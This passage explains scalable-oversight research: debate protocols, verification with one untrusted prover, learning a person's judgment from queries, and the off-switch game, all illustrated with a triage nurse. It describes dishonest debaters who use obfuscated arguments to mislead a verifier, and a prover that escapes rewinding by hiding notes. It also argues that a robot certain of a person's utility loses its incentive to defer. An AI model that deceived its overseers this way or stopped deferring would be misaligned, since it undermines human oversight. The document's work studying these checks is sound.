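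The K a program needs varies widely. Suppose M outputs "yes" only if the nurse says "can wait" about all 10,000 callers, and the nurse is certain to say so each time. If each probability dropped from 1 to 0.9999, M's probability of "yes" would fall from 1 to 0.37, so K has to be in the thousands. A majority vote over 99 verdicts, each of which is "now" with probability 2/3, needs a K of only about 4. Every program with T steps meets the condition for some K of order T, but the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

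### How large is the constant?

The number of questions in this protocol is of order K², so for a fixed K it doesn't grow with the length of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K and r = 192·d²·log 100, where the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, this gives

d = 150 and r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

If B stops the debate, the protocol uses more human judgment than running M directly, unless M asks more than 20 million questions. A nurse who gave one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need about 113 years to answer that many. For K = 4, r is 318 million.

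The number of answers is so large mainly because the verifier has to measure a probability very precisely. With d = 150, the permitted error is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point. A loose estimate in the proof also inflates the number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the same guarantee with a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. That version uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those.

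A single debate is only moderately reliable. If M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5. If M outputs "yes" with probability at most 1/3, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would raise the reliability to 99 per cent.

The model requires independent answers to the same question throughout a debate, which one nurse could not realistically give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example uses a group of raters. An AI system is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and debater A leaves one out, claiming that people would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If debater B objects, raters judge the study, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. The oracle here represents a population, and its probabilities describe how often people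 disagree with each other rather than how often one person's answer changes.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In every version of doubly-efficient debate, A has to work through the whole computation, even when it doesn't write all of it out. For a large task, a more practical method would be for A to divide its claim into sub-claims and B to choose one to examine. A would then divide that one, and so on, and the person would judge only the small claim left at the end.

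This invites a form of cheating called an *obfuscated argument*. For example, a dishonest A might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. B knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and will probably choose the wrong one.

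In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, B instead assigns each sub-claim a probability. A must choose one of them and say whether it is too high or too low. A gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to B's error. In the factoring example, B gives each range a one in ten chance of containing the smaller factor. Any range A chooses probably doesn't contain it, so B is off by only 0.1. If A divides that range into ten again, B's error shrinks to 0.01. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it has no large error to exploit. Human judgment enters only in the last round.

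An honest A can win only if its argument is *stable*. For a number ρ, an argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Without this condition, B could defeat a correct but delicate argument by expressing a small doubt about each part. The paper's 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem. Three of the authors traced that error to the earlier definition of stability.

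The guarantee against a dishonest A holds on average over a range of questions, and B needs more computing power than A. The computation B needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99.

### Counting bits instead of judgments

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) appears to reduce the human effort further. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly, counting both the original input and everything the provers write. It proves that debate can efficiently decide exactly the problems for which this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

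The verifier again checks one step. If a circuit of simple logic gates computes the answer, the verifier needs at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, B's pointer to the faulty gate takes 20 bits. The verifier then reads the three values that A claimed for the gate's output and two inputs, which brings the total to 23 bits. Any function that depends on all n of its inputs needs at least log₂ n bits, so there is little room for improvement. Showing that some problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, needs even log₂ n + 6 bits would settle a long-standing question by proving that the problem requires larger circuits than anyone has yet shown to be necessary.

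These bits measure how much the verifier reads, whereas the earlier theorems count how many times a person exercises judgment. A computer can check whether a gate's output follows from its inputs, so a debate could require 23 bits of reading and no human judgment. If the disputed step is a triage verdict, the verifier has to read the 20 facts about the caller, and then the nurse still has to decide. The result therefore limits how much reading it takes to find the right question to ask, but doesn't make that question easier to answer.

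### Can a single prover be enough?

Debate relies on the provers being well matched and on one of them telling the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say both assumptions may be unrealistic and ask what a verifier can do with one untrusted prover.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no single-prover method works for all programs that consult an oracle. To see why, suppose M asks whether all 10,000 callers in the hospital's log can wait, and A has misreported one verdict. A verifier who checks 20 entries at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding it. In a debate, B points to the entry, and the verifier needs to ask only one question.

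Chen and colleagues found two conditions under which one prover is enough. The first is that M is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The most economical version of their method works as follows:

1. The prover lists every question that M asks, with the claimed answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that fixes the list.
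2. The prover shows, by an established technique, that M would output "yes" if those answers were right.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the person.

If "yes" is the wrong output, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be false, and the probability that the verifier misses all of them is less than 0.14. Suppose the dispatch system disagreed with the nurse about 1,500 callers. To bring the count down to 500, the prover has to falsify 1,000 verdicts, a tenth of the log. Checking 20 entries would expose this 88 per cent of the time. If the true count were 501, the prover would need to falsify only one verdict, and spot checks would almost certainly miss it.

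The second condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover constructs a polynomial, G, that encodes M's questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. Another polynomial, F, encodes the answers. If all the answers are right, F(u) = O(G(u)) for every u in the field. If any answer is wrong, the two sides agree at very few values of u, so the verifier can test the answers by choosing u at random and asking the oracle a single question, G(u).

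That question is almost never about a real case, because G(u) usually falls between the questions that M asks. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone can query the oracle at such points. This is reasonable for a database, because a computer can extend it to a polynomial, but the nurse would again have to judge a caller with a fever of 3.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic code with a verifier's ability to save and restore the state of any AI system running on the verifier's machine. The AI system, called the prover, first settles on its list of answers. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the prover to its state just after it settled on the list, and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the first request, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but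 not against one that can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

For an ε-robust program, the number of questions to the oracle is again of order 1/ε. Guan and colleagues tested the method with a neural network in place of the human judge. The network received six pixels of a handwritten digit and classified the image as, for instance, a 5 or not a 5. A program ran the network on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, regardless of the number of votes, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

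The verifier needed few queries because the vote was robust. In a typical image, reversing the outcome would have required changing about 31 per cent of the answers, and the experimenters had selected images with a clear majority. For a plain vote with that margin, the verifier could have reached similar certainty without a prover by polling about 115 random sets of pixels. A prover is more useful when each question depends on earlier answers, because the verifier then can't know which questions to sample without running the program.

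The method removes the need for a truthful prover but treats the oracle as before. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer never depends on earlier queries. Restoring the AI system to a saved state enforces this, but no one can restore the nurse to an earlier state.

### What black-box access costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much is lost under the black-box assumption when provers divide claims into sub-claims. In its protocol, A divides a claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, A loses immediately. Otherwise, B picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the sub-claims combine, and A divides that one. After d rounds, the person judges the remaining claim.

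In their main example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose A says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is actually false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so B can pick one at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper, without knowing which ones are bad. If A says that only 50 papers are correct and support the claim, a single bad one is enough to make the claim false, and B's chance of picking it is one in 50.

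The measure of sensitivity, ρ, generalises this calculation. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, and B picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. This number, called *fractional block sensitivity*, is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. For the 99 papers it works out as follows:

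| Papers that A says support the claim | Errors needed to reverse the majority | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 30 |

Li and colleagues round the value for 66 papers to ρ = 4. If the argument has five levels, each with 99 sub-claims and ρ = 4, B catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would catch it 99 per cent of the time. The person answers one question per repetition, so at one a minute this would take about ten eight-hour days. Judging every claim at the bottom level would take 99⁵ answers, or about 9.5 billion, which is 54,000 years of eight-hour days. An honest A with a stable argument never loses, so the repetitions cause no false alarms. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives its guarantee for each question.

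They also proved that no method can do much better with black-box access. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then a checker that asks m questions can tell a true top-level claim from a false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90 per cent of the time on both true and false claims, it needs at least 0.8·ρ^d questions, or 820 when ρ = 4 and d = 5.

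The bound is consistent with the protocol in which B points to an error and the person answers once, because Li and colleagues treat B and the verifier as one checker, so B's predictions of the person's answers count as questions too. In doubly-efficient debate, the person still answers only once, but B may have to work through all 9.5 billion claims to find the error. An AI system could therefore still save the person's time, provided that it can accurately predict an enormous number of their answers.

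Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They doubt that the techniques behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted, because that would amount to reading the code that produces a person's judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

### Does structure turn the oracle back into a type?

The proof of the lower bound shows what a weaker assumption would have to do. For any checker, Li and colleagues look for a set of answers that the checker is unlikely to ask about but that would reverse the conclusion if flipped. They imagine a second person who gives the opposite answers on that set and agrees with the first person everywhere else. The checker will usually fail to tell them apart, although the claim is true for only one of them.

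This argument works only if the second person could exist. With black-box access they could, because any function could be someone's judgment. If the hospital knew that every nurse adds up 20 weights and compares the total with a threshold, there might be no nurse who differs from this one in exactly the required places, in which case the bound would no longer apply. But that assumption specifies a set of possible functions, which an assistance game calls Θ.

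A low-degree oracle gives verdicts that fit a polynomial of limited degree. Any table of verdicts on 20 yes-or-no facts extends to a polynomial of degree at most 20, so for the nurse a limit of 20 excludes nothing. A limit of 2 is a strong assumption, because the verdicts on the 211 callers with at most two facts present would determine all the others. The nurse would then have a hidden type made up of the polynomial's 211 coefficients.

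The result is still not a full assistance game. It needs no prior over the possible functions, no reward and no theory of how people choose, because the guarantees hold for every function in the set. Checking can also take far fewer questions than learning. A verifier who could query the polynomial at any point would need one question to check a computation, compared with 211 to learn the nurse's rule. However, assuming that the nurse's real judgment lies in the set carries the same risk as choosing Θ badly. If it lies outside the set, the guarantees no longer apply, and the answers collected so far may not reveal this.

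Robustness, stability and the Lipschitz condition avoid this risk because they restrict the program instead of the range of judgments a person might have. The hospital can examine its own audit procedure and redesign it if it depends too much on individual verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, though this helps less if they all make the same mistakes.

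Some steps are hard to protect in this way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point, and gives the example of spelling out what a question means before gathering evidence on it. In the hospital's audit, someone has to decide whether a person who hung up after ten seconds counts as a caller. If many calls ended that way, this one decision could change the result, however many later verdicts agree. The agenda asks whether some equivalent of error correction could turn an unstable argument in ordinary language into a stable one.

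## How many questions does it take to learn a person's judgment, and when is one more worth asking?

A system that will sort callers on its own has to learn the nurse's rule or a close approximation, although a verifier can check one computation without learning it. For the same nurse and list of callers, learning the rule can take ten questions or more than a million, depending on the information the system starts with about the rule.

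### From ten questions to a million

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, modelled a teacher as a group of oracles that answer particular kinds of question about an unknown set. For the nurse, the unknown set is the callers who should go straight through. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one case and asks whether it belongs to the set. The learner can invent the case, which is easy when a case is a list of 20 facts, though Angluin warned that inventing one may be hard for something like an X-ray.

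Suppose the nurse places every caller on a severity scale from 0 to 1 and says "now" to those above some cutoff. The system first asks about a caller at 0.5. If the answer is "now", the cutoff lies in the lower half, so the system next asks about a caller at 0.25. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers locate the cutoff to within 1/1,024. But if the system knows of no pattern in the nurse's verdicts, it has to ask about all 1,048,576 callers.

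A weighted sum of the 20 facts has 21 parameters: 20 weights and a threshold. If the nurse could report how far each caller's total lies above or below the threshold, 21 questions would be enough. One question about a caller with none of the facts would reveal the threshold, and 20 more about callers with exactly one fact each would then reveal the weights.

However, the nurse gives only verdicts, and a weighted sum can pick out a single caller. Such a rule gives a weight of +1 to each fact that this caller has and −1 to each fact the caller lacks, with the threshold just below the caller's total. Everyone else scores at least 1 less and can wait. The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* calls such rules "needle in a haystack", and no method of finding the one caller beats checking callers one by one. The rule that sends nobody through is also a weighted sum, so in the worst case the system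 has to ask about every caller, just as it would if it knew nothing about the nurse's rule.

The number of questions grows with the number of parameters, here 21, if the system can accept a few errors. Suppose it watches the nurse handle randomly chosen callers and keeps any weighted sum that fits the verdicts so far. A rule that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of callers fits m random verdicts with probability below 0.99^m. There are fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ different rules, so after about 28,000 verdicts the chance that any rule this inaccurate still fits is below 5 per cent. A needle causes no trouble here, because its caller is either common enough to turn up in the sample or so rare that missing it causes few errors.

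### Letting the nurse correct a proposed rule

In Angluin's *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole rule, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample. This can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose the system always proposes the rule that gives each caller the majority verdict of all the weighted sums that are still possible. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those sums, so the nurse needs to correct the system fewer than 400 times. The system could also learn on the job by giving provisional verdicts that the nurse overrules when they are wrong, but the nurse would have to check every verdict to catch the errors. Computing the majority is also a problem, because no computer can store 2⁴⁰⁰ rules.

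Proposals and invented cases work well together. An earlier example was a nurse who sends a caller straight through for fever with recent travel or for chest pain over the age of 65, which no weighted sum can represent. Angluin's method would learn this rule as follows:

1. The system proposes that nobody goes straight through. The nurse objects with a counterexample, say a 70-year-old with chest pain, a cough and a headache.
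2. The system removes one fact at a time and asks about the resulting caller. Without the cough the verdict is still "now", so the system leaves the cough out. Without the chest pain it is "can wait", so the chest pain stays. This ends with chest pain over the age of 65.
3. The system proposes that condition as the whole rule. The nurse objects with a feverish traveller, and the same trimming yields the other condition.
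4. The system proposes both conditions, and the nurse accepts.

The method works for any list of alternative conditions, provided that no fact makes a caller less urgent. With m conditions and n facts, it takes at most m + 1 proposals and mn invented cases. For this nurse, that is three proposals and 40 callers. These limits depend on the counterexamples. Angluin proved that if the teacher only accepts or rejects proposals, without giving counterexamples, some rules with 20 facts and 11 conditions take at least 1,023 questions.

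An expert may be unable to judge a whole rule, so Angluin suggested testing it on random cases instead. If a rule is wrong about more than 1 per cent of callers, testing it on 300 random callers has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

### Measuring what the answers can settle

The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to the number of questions. Learning theorists use other measures, called dimensions, of which Angluin (2001), in *Queries Revisited*, lists eight. Three are enough to explain the cases above:

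- The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* is the largest number of cases to which a set of rules can give every possible pattern of verdicts. The number of random examples needed for approximate learning grows roughly in proportion to it.
- The *extended teaching dimension* concerns patterns of verdicts on the whole list, including patterns that no rule in the set produces. It is the number of cases that one has to reveal, for the most awkward pattern, to leave at most one rule that fits.
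- The *star number* is the size of the largest group of cases in which one rule has, for every case in the group, a rival that disagrees with it there and nowhere else in the group.

| What the system knows | Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Star number | Verdicts needed to learn the rule exactly, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cutoff at one of 1,024 positions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
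| Exactly one caller goes straight through | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| The rule is a weighted sum of 20 facts | 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The extended teaching dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of questions. A questioner can find the majority verdict of the remaining rules on every caller, choose a small group of callers on which at most one rule matches all of those verdicts, and ask the nurse about that group. If every answer matches the majority, at most one rule is left, and if any answer differs, at least half of the remaining rules are eliminated. The number of questions is therefore at most the dimension times the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is 20 for the cutoff.

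*A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* proves that this measure and two others, certificates and the strong consistency dimension, are versions of one idea. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues found a similar condition for every combination of Angluin's types of question. Learning takes a manageable number of questions exactly when, however far the learner has narrowed down the possible rules, there is still a good question to ask.

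A fourth measure, the *eluder dimension*, also covers functions that return numbers, such as the probability that the nurse says "now". It is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which each case is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that its answer could still be a surprise. A case is independent at precision ε if two functions in the class can differ by at most ε on all the earlier cases together (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and still differ by more than ε on the new one. For functions that return the weighted sum itself, this dimension is of the same order as the number of parameters.

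For verdicts, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a version of the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The star number determines how many labels a learner needs when it can choose its questions from a pool, and the threshold dimension determines how many errors it makes when it has to take cases as they come. A cutoff on an infinitely fine scale has a star number of 2 but an infinite threshold dimension. A learner that chooses its own questions narrows down the cutoff quickly, but an opponent who chooses them can always find another case in the range where the cutoff might still lie.

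### Noisy verdicts

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a bound for people who sometimes give the wrong answer. Their system first explores its environment without any reward and collects a pool of situations. It then asks a person to label some of them "good" or "bad". The person calls situation z good with probability f(z), and the correct label is the likelier of the two. The proof needs three assumptions:

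- Every answer is an independent draw.
- The function f belongs to a class that the system knows.
- There is a margin Δ such that f(z) differs from 1/2 by more than Δ in every situation. For an expert who is right at least 80 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.3.

The system picks the situation on which two functions could still differ most while nearly agreeing on everything picked so far. This choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch. For a task with H steps, the number of questions is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

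H · dim²/Δ²

where dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and a measure of how many distinguishable functions the class contains. With high probability, the system then labels every situation in the pool correctly. Demanding a better final policy takes more exploration but no more questions.

For triage, with H = 1, dim = 21 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives 4,900 questions before constants. But the margin is a severe restriction. In the simplest class that Kong and Yang consider, f is itself a weighted sum. If all 1,048,576 combinations can occur, any fact that can change a verdict must move the probability of "now" from below 0.2 to above 0.8. Since a probability must stay between 0 and 1, only one fact can do this. For all 20 facts to matter, Δ must be below 1/40, and the formula gives more than 700,000 questions. The guarantee is useful only if borderline callers are rare enough in practice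 to leave out.

Kong and Yang's simulation needed about 70 chosen questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 unselected ones. With the number of questions fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) also uses the eluder dimension to show when the number of labels can stay constant however small the target error ε is. In earlier analyses, the number rose with the logarithm of 1/ε.

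### What kind of question to ask

Suppose the nurse sorts callers to eight destinations, such as an ambulance, a clinic or a pharmacy, and answers only yes or no. Asking about one destination at a time can take seven questions per caller, while asking about groups of destinations takes three. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, turned this difference into a measure called the *query dimension*. For a set C of possible labels, they define the cost of telling them apart as

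ρ(C) = min over strategies of depth × (|C| − 1)/(groups − 1)

where the depth is the largest number of questions that the strategy asks, and the groups are the sets of labels that its answers separate. The query dimension D adds up these costs over cases whose labels would remain open even if the system knew the labels of all the others. For a nurse with no known structure, D is about 7.3 million with one-destination questions and 3.1 million with questions about any group.

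In this model, cases arrive at random and the system asks one question about each. Hutton and colleagues proved that reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of D/ε questions and at most on the order of D²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D measures the person's possible rules and the permitted questions together. If some permitted question can always split the remaining labels into two groups of similar size, on the order of D/ε questions are enough.

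The system could also ask which of two callers should go first. In the common Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the noisy-choice formula, the probability of choosing a caller depends on the difference in urgency. If one caller is much more urgent, the answer is nearly certain and reveals little about the size of the difference. Earlier bounds therefore contained a factor κ, which exceeds 22,000 if urgency runs from −5 to 5.

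In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) removed κ from the main term of the bound, though it remains in a smaller one. Their method picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. As it learns, it compares good options with each other, and these close comparisons are informative. They conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This applies when the goal is to collect as much reward as possible, which doesn't require knowing how bad the poor options are.

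A sentence can convey more than either kind of answer. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) defines a *transfer eluder dimension*, which is small when one piece of feedback reveals a lot about the reward. If the nurse says that everyone with chest pain goes straight through, we learn the nurse's judgment on 524,288 callers at once, provided the nurse follows that rule in practice.

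*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a robot learned to predict a person's preferences with an error of 10 per cent. The robot needed 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen for their expected information, and 413 when they were chosen to test the boundary between preferences. As the number of features that determined the simulated preferences grew, the information-based method lost its advantage over random choice and eventually needed more questions.

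Prior knowledge can help choose which questions to ask. People who teach a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the robot a prior that directs its questions to the neglected aspects, and the robot explains to the person what each question is about. In simulation, the prior improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when questions were few. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more.

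### A hidden utility and several people to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) combines a hidden type with people who answer queries. In its *Hidden Utility Bandit*, several teachers know the utilities of items, but the system cannot see them. At each step, the system either draws an item from one of several sources, receiving its utility without observing it, or pays a teacher to compare two items. The teachers' answers follow the noisy-choice formula, and each teacher has their own reliability β and price. The utility function is a hidden type, fixed throughout and shared by all the teachers. The teachers behave as stochastic oracles, since they answer only when asked and don't adapt their answers to what the system believes. The paper describes this as an assistance game in which the people's behaviour is fixed, so only the system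 has a planning problem to solve.

In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can consult professors about which kinds of paper are relevant. Application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At one conference, 80 per cent of papers are applications and the rest are theory, so the average is 6.6. At another, 20 per cent are applications and the rest are benchmarks, so the average is 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better.

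A professor who never errs prefers applications to benchmarks whether applications are worth 8 or 6, so asking this professor doesn't help to choose a conference. A professor with β = 1 prefers applications 95 per cent of the time if they are worth 8 and 73 per cent of the time if they are worth 6, and about 25 answers would usually distinguish the two. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) works out conditions under which a less reliable teacher is more informative. But a professor can also err too often to be useful. One professor in the conference example has β = 0.01, so the percentages are 50.75 and 50.25, and distinguishing them would take over 100,000 answers. Learning from errors also depends on the noisy-choice formula correctly describing how they become rarer as the difference in value grows.

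Freedman and colleagues tested a method that plans several steps ahead to decide whether to ask a question and which teacher to ask. On 20 problems, it earned more reward than methods that gathered feedback for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. Letting the system choose the teacher also worked better than assigning one at random.

In a second test, the sources were candidate COVID-19 vaccines and the "teachers" were three tests for infection, costing $1.20, $42 and $62. A policy that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than the active method, because the information from testing cost more than it returned over the period of the trial. However, the random policy did not identify the best vaccine.

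### Should the system ask before it acts?

A person's answer can settle the case at hand as well as teach the system about future ones. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and let the person allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows whether the action is good. They proved that if the person never errs, letting the person decide is never worse than either alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful. The model leaves out the time and effort that asking takes.

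Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise.

| Option | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is harmful (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask a person who errs at rate η | 1 − η | −η | 0.6 − η |

An errorless person improves on acting alone by 0.4, because they prevent the harmful action and allow the good one. For a person who errs, the last row comes from 0.6(1 − η) − 0.4η = 0.6 − η. The advantage over acting alone is 0.4 − η, which vanishes at η = 0.4. At that point the person errs as often as the robot would by simply going ahead. If the action is good with probability p, then asking at cost c is worthwhile when

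min(p, 1 − p) > η + c.

If the robot could overrule the person, no answer could change what it does when η is above 0.4, so asking would only add the cost of the question.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. The value of asking is the probability that the action is good and the person allows it, times the average benefit of such actions, minus the probability that the action is harmful and the person allows it, times the average harm of such actions. When the stakes are unequal, even a fairly reliable person may therefore not be worth asking. If the harmful outcome is worth −10 instead of −1, acting alone is worth −3.4, which is worse than switching off, worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 − 4.6η, where η is the person's error rate, so it is better than switching off only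 if η is below 0.13.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. This strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

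### When does the reason to ask run out?

A robot's incentive to defer to a person falls to zero as it becomes certain of the person's utility. If it is certain and believes the person may err, it does better not to ask.

This can happen quickly, as the example of the cautious or sparing nurse shows. Suppose sending a caller with mild chest pain straight through is worth +1 if the nurse is cautious and −1 if the nurse is sparing, and letting the caller wait is worth 0. With β = 2, the nurse errs 12 per cent of the time. When the probability of "cautious" is 0.3, letting the nurse decide adds 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18 to the expected value. After the nurse has said "now" once, the probability is 0.76 and asking again adds 0.12. After a second "now", it is 0.96, and a third answer could not change the system's decision. The system then also has no reason to ask about other callers on whom the two types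 disagree in this way.

If the system instead treats every verdict as an independent coin toss, p stays at 0.5 for every caller it hasn't asked about. Even after a million verdicts, consulting a nurse who never errs still adds 0.5 for each unfamiliar caller.

Structure in a person's verdicts therefore makes early questions worth more and late ones worth less. If a thousand callers with mild chest pain are still to come, the first answer from the nurse, who is either cautious or sparing, is worth about 180 because the system can apply it to all of them. If the verdicts are independent, an answer is worth 0.5 because it applies to only one caller. With a penalty of 1 per question, the system should consult the nurse in the first situation and never in the second.

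The names of the models play no part in this contrast. One can check this by keeping the nurse an errorless oracle throughout and changing only the prior. Let the nurse have said "now" about one caller, and let sending another caller through be worth +1 if the nurse would also say "now" and −1 if not:

| Prior over the nurse's function | Probability of "now" for the new caller | What asking adds |
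|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian process, callers differ in 20 facts | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian process, callers differ in 10 facts | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian process, callers differ in 1 fact | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Calling the nurse's whole table of verdicts a hidden type would not change the figures. If the table's entries were independent, the system would still have a reason to ask about every new caller until the list ran out. By contrast, an oracle known to fit a polynomial of degree 2 can be learned completely from 211 well-chosen answers, so further questions would add nothing.

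But the system calculates the value of asking from its own beliefs, which can be wrong. A system that considers only weighted sums may become nearly certain about the nurse who looks for fever with travel, or chest pain in callers over 65. It will then assign no value to asking about the callers it gets wrong. One remedy is to reserve some probability for the possibility that it has missed the pattern. If the system gives a 1 per cent chance that the nurse's verdict on a new caller is a coin toss, and is otherwise sure of "now", asking adds 0.005 when the stakes are ±1, which is too little to justify a question, but 5 when the stakes are ±1,000.

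A system that has learned a person's utility exactly can still have a reason to ask if the person knows something about the situation that the system does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about robots that lack some key fact. For example, a system with a perfect copy of the nurse's rule for the 20 facts should still consult a nurse who can hear that the caller is short of breath.

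## Can yes-or-no answers convey the ability to produce something new?

So far the nurse has only judged cases that someone else supplied. An experienced nurse might also write a question nobody else had thought of, for example while improving the script that call handlers read from. The oracle model suits judging well, because skilled people can often respond to endless new cases without being able to state a rule. Whether it also covers writing new questions depends on what kind of answer the oracle can return.

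### Skill without a stated rule

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that people can have a skill without being able to put it into words. A wit makes good jokes and spots bad ones but has no recipe for either. A boy can learn chess by watching games and noticing which of his own moves other players accept, and may learn to play correctly without being able to recite the rules. The other players' verdicts teach him which moves are legal, though not which are strong.

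Ryle's opponents held that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. Ryle replied that picking the one relevant rule out of thousands is also something people do well or badly. If doing it well meant considering a further rule, nobody could begin to act.

On Ryle's own account, knowing how to do something is a disposition, like brittleness. A brittle glass would shatter if struck, even if no one ever strikes it. H has the same conditional form, because for each caller it gives the verdict the nurse would reach if asked. It needs no rule behind the verdicts.

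An oracle that answers only "good knot" or "bad knot" captures a small part of what it is to know how to tie a clove hitch. Ryle thought that skills show themselves in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in only one. Someone who knows how to tie the knot can also correct a pupil's attempt, or work out from a failed knot what went wrong.

The argument about considering rules doesn't refute the hidden-type model either, because an assistance game doesn't require the person to consult θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* cites the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of people leaving a room, who act on their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without putting it into words. A nurse's θ could guide verdicts in the same way.

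### Skill as knowledge of a fact

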